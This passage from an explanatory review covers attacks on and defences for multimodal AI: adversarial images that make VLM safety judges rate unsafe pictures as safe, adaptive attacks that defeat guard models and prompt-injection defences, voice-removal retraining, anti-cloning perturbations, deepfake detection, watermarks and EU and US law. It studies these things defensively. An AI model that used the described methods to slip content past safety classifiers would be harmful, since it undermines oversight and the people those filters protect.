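A guard that examines images is often a vision-language model itself, so an altered image can fool it too. In June 2026, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, showed how an attacker can make unsafe pictures look safe to such a judge. The attacker chooses a harmless scene, writes yes-or-no questions $q_i$ about it, and alters the unsafe picture so that the judge answers "yes". The attack also moves the judge's hidden state $h$ towards μ, the average state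 for pictures with high scores:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(\text{yes}\mid x+\delta,\,q_i)+\lambda\,\|h(x+\delta)-\mu\|_2^2 .$$

The researchers altered 750 unsafe pictures at ε = 8/255 and tested them on judges built from the open model Qwen2.5-VL. With a short safety prompt, the alterations raised the average safety score from 27.9 to 83.3 out of 100. With four other ways of asking the model to judge, they raised it by 17 to 44 points. One of these four gave the unaltered pictures an average of 81.8, so a judge can be unreliable even without an attack.

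The images also worked against two dedicated safety models, raising the average score from 26.5 to 60.7 on one and from 34.8 to 61.7 on the other. Both were built on the same kind of open model that the researchers used to make the images.

The evidence on commercial judges is much weaker. GPT-5's scores rose by at most 0.7 points out of 100, although Wang and colleagues describe the transfer to it as robust. GPT-5 was also judging image quality, not safety. The results are a serious warning about open judges, but they don't show that an attacker could get unsafe pictures past a commercial one.

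### Removing a voice from a model

A voice-cloning service can refuse recordings of certain people, but anyone who downloads the model can skip that check. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* tries to remove the model's ability to clone those people's voices. The researchers retrained part of StyleTTS2, an open text-to-speech model, so that a recording of a blocked speaker produces a permitted speaker's voice instead. Their strongest version also penalised the model for staying close to a blocked voice.

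The table gives results for speakers from the model's original training data, whose voices were harder to remove than those of new speakers. Similarity measures how closely the generated speech matches the recording the user supplied. Word error rate measures how often a speech recogniser got words wrong when transcribing the generated speech.

| Speakers removed | Similarity, blocked | Similarity, permitted | Word errors, blocked (%) |
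|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.87 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 5.3 |

For comparison, replacing a blocked recording with another person's gave a similarity of about 0.63. Removing one speaker therefore worked well, although speech from that person's recordings became less clear. With 15 speakers removed, the output was still somewhat more similar to the blocked person than a different voice would be. With 100, the scores for blocked and permitted speakers overlapped heavily, and permitted voices became less accurate too. The method seems to work less well as more speakers are removed because moving a voice away from one blocked speaker can move it towards another.

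The researchers also warn that the output often closely resembled another blocked speaker, with a similarity of 0.91 when they removed 15 people. But a perfect filter, which always substituted a permitted person's recording, had the same score. The high similarity may therefore be due more to the measuring model rating different voices as alike than to a failure to remove the blocked speakers.

A filter based on voice similarity mistook so many permitted speakers for blocked ones that their average similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.63. Retraining avoided this for one speaker, but the study included no listening test and no attempt to recover a removed voice. Someone with the model's parameters might be able to retrain it to restore the voice, and anyone who had already downloaded the original version could keep using that version.

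### When the attacker knows the defence

A developer has to choose a defence before release, while an attacker can study it and keep trying. Tests that reuse old attacks therefore measure whether the defence stops those attacks, not whether it stops the next one. In a fairer test, the attacker combines the original goal with the goal of avoiding the defence:

$$\min_{\delta}\;L_{\text{attack}}(x+\delta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{defence}}(x+\delta),$$

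where $L_{\text{defence}}$ is high when the defence would detect or block the input, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 text defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Circuit breakers failed on every request, and this time the attacker needed only ordinary text. The attack success rate against one prompt injection defence rose from 2% to 96%.

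Guard models did little better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth. The attacker could see each guard's verdict and confidence score, which a real service may hide. Adding more guards didn't solve the problem, but the researchers still consider guards useful against unsophisticated attackers.

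People found weaknesses that an automated search missed. On the same set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against a determined group of people.

These were text attacks, so the figures don't carry over directly to images and sound. Images and sound may be easier to attack, because gradient methods work much better on pixels than on words. Nasr and colleagues point to adversarial training as the approach that has provided real robustness for images, as long as developers generate new attacks throughout training.

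Researchers have tested some newer image defences against attackers who know how they work. FlowGuard, from *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026), compares a model's predictions for the first word of its answer when it uses the picture, the text or both. The researchers built attacks that imitate the pattern of harmless inputs, and these succeeded only 6.8% of the time at the highest λ tested.

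FlowGuard itself could barely tell those attacks from harmless inputs, scoring 0.518 where guessing would score 0.5. The attacks' success rate was low because it is hard to imitate a harmless input and produce a harmful answer at the same time. The attacker also optimised an approximation of FlowGuard's score, so a more direct attack might succeed more often.

### Protection and its costs

The table compares some of these defences, but they can't be ranked because the studies measured such different things. The circuit-breaker figures are for text requests to Llama 3.

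| Defence | Result under attack | Effect on ordinary use | Extra time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust encoder with adversarial training | Captioning score of 43.5, up from 1.1 | Captioning score of 92.1, down from 100.3 | None |
| Circuit breakers | 3.1% average success at first, 100% in later tests | 6.2% of harmless requests refused, up from 2.2% | None |
| AudioGuard | 87.1% of verdicts correct | False alarms counted in the same figure | 1.4 seconds |
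| Removal of one speaker | Similarity of 0.48, down from 0.88 | Permitted voices unchanged at 0.87 | None |

A rise in refusals from 2.2% to 6.2% means 40 more refusals for every 1,000 harmless requests. That is noticeable on a popular service, but far less disruptive than the defensive prompt that Feng and colleagues tested, which made audio models refuse nearly half of harmless requests. VPA-Guard refused fewer harmless video requests, but about half of the attacks still succeeded.

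Defences that change the model's parameters take effort to train but add no step when someone uses the model. Purification and guards add a step to every request. According to Nie and colleagues, many defences that process each input cause delays that are a barrier to real-time use. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording and Gemini 3 took 3.2, but AudioGuard ran on a local graphics processor, while the Gemini figure includes the time to reach Google's service. A delay of 1.4 seconds hardly matters when someone uploads a sample for voice cloning, but it would be an awkward pause before every reply in a spoken conversation.

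## What can protect people outside the AI system?

A defence inside one company's service cannot protect someone whose photograph or recording is put into an open generator without filters. That person can try to alter it before publishing it, to make it harder for AI models to use. After someone has made a fake, platforms can look for signs that it is synthetic, and the law can require companies to label or remove it.

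### Spoiling a photograph in advance

A protective perturbation uses the attacker's mathematics in reverse. The owner of a photograph $x$ looks for a small change that ruins whatever a generator $G$ makes from it:

$$\max_{\delta}\;D\big(G(x+\delta),\,G(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where $D$ measures how much the two videos differ. Any unusable video will do, which should make this easier than forcing a chosen output. But the owner has to fix δ before knowing which generator someone will use, and can't change it once the picture is online.

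In *I2VGuard*, Gui, Guo and colleagues combined three such goals. The first moves the encoder's features towards those of a low-quality picture. The second disturbs the between-frame attention that keeps motion coherent, and the third pushes the denoised result away from the original video. The table gives average scores for the generated clips, where lower scores mean more damage.

| Generator and picture | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Aesthetic quality | Image quality |
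|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion, original | 95.9 | 97.9 | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, random noise | 94.9 | 97.7 | 56.5 | 67.3 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, protected | 91.6 | 97.2 | 53.4 | 64.4 |
| CogVideoX, original | 97.0 | 99.2 | 59.9 | 67.6 |
| CogVideoX, protected | 93.5 | 98.0 | 54.0 | 65.2 |

These drops are modest, and they measure video quality, not whether viewers recognise the person. A slightly distorted clip of a recognisable person can still deceive. The abstract of *I2VGuard* (2025) limits the claim to white-box generators, and the supplement shows the protection surviving JPEG compression and added noise only in example clips.

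In *IPV-Bench*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested I2VGuard and four other protections on the same 500 pictures, all at ε = 16/255. They animated the pictures with three open generators and Seedance, ByteDance's commercial generator. Two random samples of unprotected videos already differ somewhat, so the researchers measured that difference many times and counted a protection as effective only if its effect was larger than 95% of those measurements.

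Only four of the 20 combinations of protection and generator passed. I2VGuard failed on Stable Video Diffusion, which its designers had targeted, but passed on Wan2.2, which they had not targeted. Random noise of the same size passed on two generators, and nothing passed on Seedance. The most disruptive protection, Mist, was also the most visible. Perturbations were most visible in smooth pictures such as faces and open landscapes, a drawback for people who want to protect portraits.

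The main measure compares whole sets of videos, so it could miss a protection that ruined only a few clips. The test also used longer clips than earlier work on Stable Video Diffusion, which may partly explain why its results differ from those of Gui and colleagues. Still, someone who posts a photograph can't control which generator another person uses to make a fake, or how long the fake is.

Li and colleagues then compressed or added noise to 150 pictures that had produced a lot of motion. Mist lost its effect on Stable Video Diffusion after every kind of processing, while I2VGuard kept its effect on Wan2.2 throughout. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that simple processing breaks the few effective cases. The bigger problem is that only three combinations of protection and model had a measurable effect even before this processing.

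The design of newer generators may be part of the reason. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier protections targeted image generators or older video designs. *Immune2V* found modern image-to-video generators highly robust to simple perturbations. Both papers propose protections built for video.

### Spoiling a recording in advance

Protection for voices has done better. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceCloak*, pursue two goals, to hide who is speaking and to make the cloned speech sound bad. For the first, they use a general speech model $R$ to turn recordings into features, and look for

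$$\max_{\delta}\;\cos\big(R(x+\delta),\,C\big)-\cos\big(R(x+\delta),\,R(x)\big),$$

where $C$ is the average of the features for speakers of the opposite gender. An impersonator moves a recording towards a victim's voice in much the same way. Here the owner moves their own recording away from themselves, and the term with $C$ gives the search a direction in which listeners should hear a large difference. Other terms disturb the cloning model's attention and its denoising steps, which lowers the quality of the speech.

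On one set of recordings, an automatic speaker check accepted 76.5% of ordinary clones as the real speaker, but only 11.4% of clones made from protected recordings. Random noise alone reduced acceptance to 55.2%, so about a third of the drop didn't require optimisation. Of the clones made from protected recordings, 71.4% both failed the speaker check and scored below 3 out of 5 for quality. The rate was 54.9% and 73.9% on two other open cloning models that Hu and colleagues had not used in the optimisation. Fifty listeners found that these clones sounded less natural and less like the speaker than clones made from recordings protected by rival methods. Protecting one recording took about two and a half minutes on a consumer graphics card.

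VoiceCloak assumes that the cloner uses a finished model. A more patient cloner can train a model further on the victim's recordings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, designed a protection for this case, and it reverses the usual goal. A model learns by reducing its error, so they choose a perturbation that makes the error small from the start:

$$\min_{\delta}\;L\big(G(x+\delta),\,x\big)+\alpha P(x+\delta),$$

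where $P$ is a penalty for audible changes. With little error left to correct, the model learns little about the voice. They report that SafeSpeech works on ten speech models, withstands attempts to remove it and takes about 11 seconds to compute for a speaker.

### When someone tries to remove the protection

A cloner who suspects that a recording is protected can first clean it with the same purification that developers use to defend models. *De-AntiFake* tested six cloning models against three older protections, AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard. The table shows the percentage of clones that one of its two speaker checks accepted as the real person. Without protection, every clone in the test had passed at least one of the checks.

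| Protection | No cleaning | Best earlier purifier | New purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15.2 | 40.1 | 66.0 |
| AttackVC | 10.8 | 73.4 | 75.0 |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6 | 65.6 | 72.3 |

The new purifier cleans the recording with a diffusion model and then restores detail using the words spoken, which these perturbations barely affect. In a listening test with 20 people, clones made from cleaned recordings also sounded more like the speaker than clones made from protected ones.

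Even without cleaning, AntiFake worked less well against cloning models that weren't available for its optimisation. The check accepted 2% to 6% of clones from the four models that were available, but 33% and 43% of clones from two that weren't.

The owner might do better by planning for the purifier. *De-AntiFake* tested this with AttackVC, giving the owner full knowledge of the purifier and approximate gradients through it. The other speaker check still accepted more than 80% of the clones made from the cleaned audio. Better gradients might help the owner, but a real owner would be in a much weaker position than the one in this test.

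*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer protections on 18 open cloning models and found that SafeSpeech and a variant of it disrupted most of them. Even after the recordings were cleaned with DEMUCS, a standard noise remover, most clones were still worse than clones of unprotected speech. This result can be compatible with the earlier one because DEMUCS was built to remove everyday noise and echo, not protective perturbations. An ordinary noise remover often isn't enough, but a purifier made for the purpose can defeat at least the older protections. Two of the models also failed badly with ordinary noise, so part of the protection comes from how fragile cloning models are.

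*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026), the newest of these protections, makes the change to a recording harder to hear. It works with the recording's frequencies and estimates how much each sound masks quieter ones nearby. After every step, it forces the perturbation back within limits based on that masking, much as projected gradient descent does when a pixel's change exceeds its limit. Protecting a recording takes 1 to 4 seconds, compared with 38 to 58 for AntiFake at its official setting.

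When Xu had full access to the encoder, a speaker check rejected at least 95% of the clones from three cloning models and 66% from a fourth. ElevenLabs's model is closed, so Xu optimised the perturbations for that test on three open models. Speaker checks rejected an average of 71.5% of the resulting clones, compared with 81.8% for AntiFake, which damaged the recordings far more. Xu doesn't compare the 71.5% with the rate for ElevenLabs clones of unprotected recordings, some of which the checks might also have rejected. A cloner can also make several attempts. If 28.5% of clones pass and attempts are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one of four will pass.

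The protection also survived four simple kinds of processing, with rejection rates of 91% or more. None of the four was a diffusion purifier like those in *De-AntiFake*, so the result is evidence that the protection withstands everyday processing, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker.

Voice protection can at least partly carry over to unseen cloning models and survive ordinary processing. There is little evidence that photograph protection does either. Neither kind of protection has been shown to hold against an opponent who builds a purifier after seeing it. This weakness may be unavoidable, because a published file stays the same while purifiers and generators improve. The owner also has to protect every recording, including old ones already online, while a cloner needs only one unprotected sample.

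### Automatic detectors

A detector looks for traces that a generator leaves in a clip, such as odd textures or unnatural changes between frames. Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real clip, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

Many detectors do no better than guessing on clips from recent generators. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on fake crisis footage. Their average AUC, where 50% is equivalent to guessing, was 51% to 57% on open generators and 44% to 54% on closed ones. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of real videos, the detectors caught at most 7.5% of the fakes on average.

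Newly designed detectors do much better in their makers' tests. The detector in *VAE Rhythm* (2026) looks for traces left by the step that turns compressed data back into frames. It averaged 83% on seven newer generators, including the four commercial ones in the DF26 collection by Shykula and colleagues. *A Generalizable and Explainable Framework for Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.939 on the latest generators it tested, down from 0.976 on a standard set. According to the paper, the score fell because newer generators leave weaker traces, and each one's traces differ from real video in their own way. A detector trained on older generators may therefore look for the wrong traces.

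Ordinary reposting makes fakes even harder to detect. *Reality Perception Gap* (November 2026) tested detectors on 10,000 real and fake videos, processed to imitate repeated compression by social networks. Compression removes faint traces that help identify fakes, and the real footage included lens effects that detectors can mistake for signs of fakery. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes.

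That false alarm rate sounds low, but most videos online are real. If a share π of videos is fake, and the detector flags a share $t$ of fakes and $f$ of real videos, the chance that a flagged video is fake is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose that one video in a thousand is fake, and that a detector catches 15% of fakes ($t$) and wrongly flags 1% of real videos ($f$). A platform that scans 100,000 videos would catch 15 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 999 real videos, so only about 1.5% of the flagged videos would be fake. The platform could use the flags to choose clips for human review, but it couldn't delete the flagged videos automatically.

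*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) also cites a test on fakes that circulated in 2024, in which no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

How well detectors catch cloned speech depends heavily on the cloning model. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on clones from their 18 models and took the median equal error rate for each model. It was 0.7% for OZSpeech and 5% for XTTS, but 34% for CosyVoice and 41% for Qwen3-TTS, not far from the 50% that guessing would give.

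Even a perfect detector would show only whether a machine made the content. It would miss a real clip with a false caption and flag a harmless AI-generated animation. It also can't show whether someone used an adversarial input. When a detector wrongly flags a genuine recording, a politician can use the result as an excuse to call the recording fake.

### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark makes detection easier because the generator adds a hidden pattern on purpose. In a simple version, the company keeps a secret list of numbers $k_i$, each +1 or −1, and adds $a k_i$ to each pixel value $x_i$. To check a picture, it computes

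$$T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i x_i .$$

$T$ is near $a$ in a marked picture and near zero in an unmarked one, where the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If the 150,528 values of a small colour picture are centred on zero and typically vary by 50 levels, chance moves $T$ by only about 0.13, so a mark that changes each value by one level is easy to detect. These small changes add up across the picture, as they do in an adversarial attack.

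Cropping or resizing can break this simple scheme because the pixels no longer line up with the secret list. Newer systems therefore use one network to add the pattern and another to find it after editing. Xu says audio watermarks tend to survive processing and even cloning, but this is a general description, not a measured survival rate.

A new generator can defeat an ordinary detector, but it doesn't make a watermark harder to detect if its developer adds one. The main weakness of watermarking is this reliance on the mark being added. Someone who runs an open model can often skip that step, so the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a clip is real. A watermark shows that a particular system probably processed the file, but not whether the content is false or who asked for it.

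A signed record of origin lets people check whether a file has changed since it was signed. A camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, along with details such as the time, the device and any edits. Anyone can check the signature, and changing even one pixel changes the fingerprint, so the file no longer matches its record. A program that supports C2PA, an industry standard for these records, can crop a picture and sign a new record that lists the crop.

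More realistic fakes don't weaken the record, but ordinary sharing can remove it. Many programs and platforms discard the extra data that holds the record when they re-encode a file, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. People can also easily remove it on purpose, and Microsoft says Storm-2139's software could do this.

A valid record proves that the holder of a key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was genuine, since a signing camera can photograph a screen. The record is also only as reliable as the signer. Phone networks have a similar system for caller numbers, and it failed with the fake Biden robocall.

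### Duties to label or remove

The EU's AI Act now requires marks of this kind. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that a grace period ended on 2 December 2026 for generative systems that were on the EU market before 2 August. Providers of these systems must now mark output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form or face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for evidently creative or satirical work.

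These duties apply to AI content whether or not it is deceptive. But the Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and someone who makes a fake to deceive is unlikely to label it. The marking duty on providers therefore matters more, although it has the same limits as the marks.

A stricter rule took effect on the same day, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It prohibits selling, supplying or using AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher.

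The ban covers general-purpose generators as well as dedicated apps. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. Grok's photo-editing feature, as first released, would be hard to defend under this rule.

The wording doesn't distinguish between a plain prompt and an adversarial input. The distinction could still matter to a provider, since safeguards that stop plain requests may fail against an optimised image, and someone will have to decide whether they were adequate. The Commission's draft guidelines may help settle this. *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027.

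Enforcement has barely begun. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 regulates the publication of intimate images, not the tools used to make them. It criminalizes knowingly publishing such images of an identifiable person without consent, under conditions that differ for adults and children. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are images made with AI or any other technology that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from authentic ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

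A victim under this law doesn't have to prove which generator made the image, or whether anyone jailbroke it. But somebody has to find and report the image, and it can spread widely in the meantime. The Act also covers only visual material, not cloned voices.

Neither the EU ban nor the American Act covers a fake video of an official destroying ballots, or a cloned voice confessing to a bribe. The EU's labelling duties may apply to them, but elsewhere victims and regulators often have to rely on older laws against fraud, defamation or impersonation. The FCC fined Steve Kramer over the fake Biden robocall under a law against misleading caller numbers, which would also have applied if a human impressionist had recorded the message.
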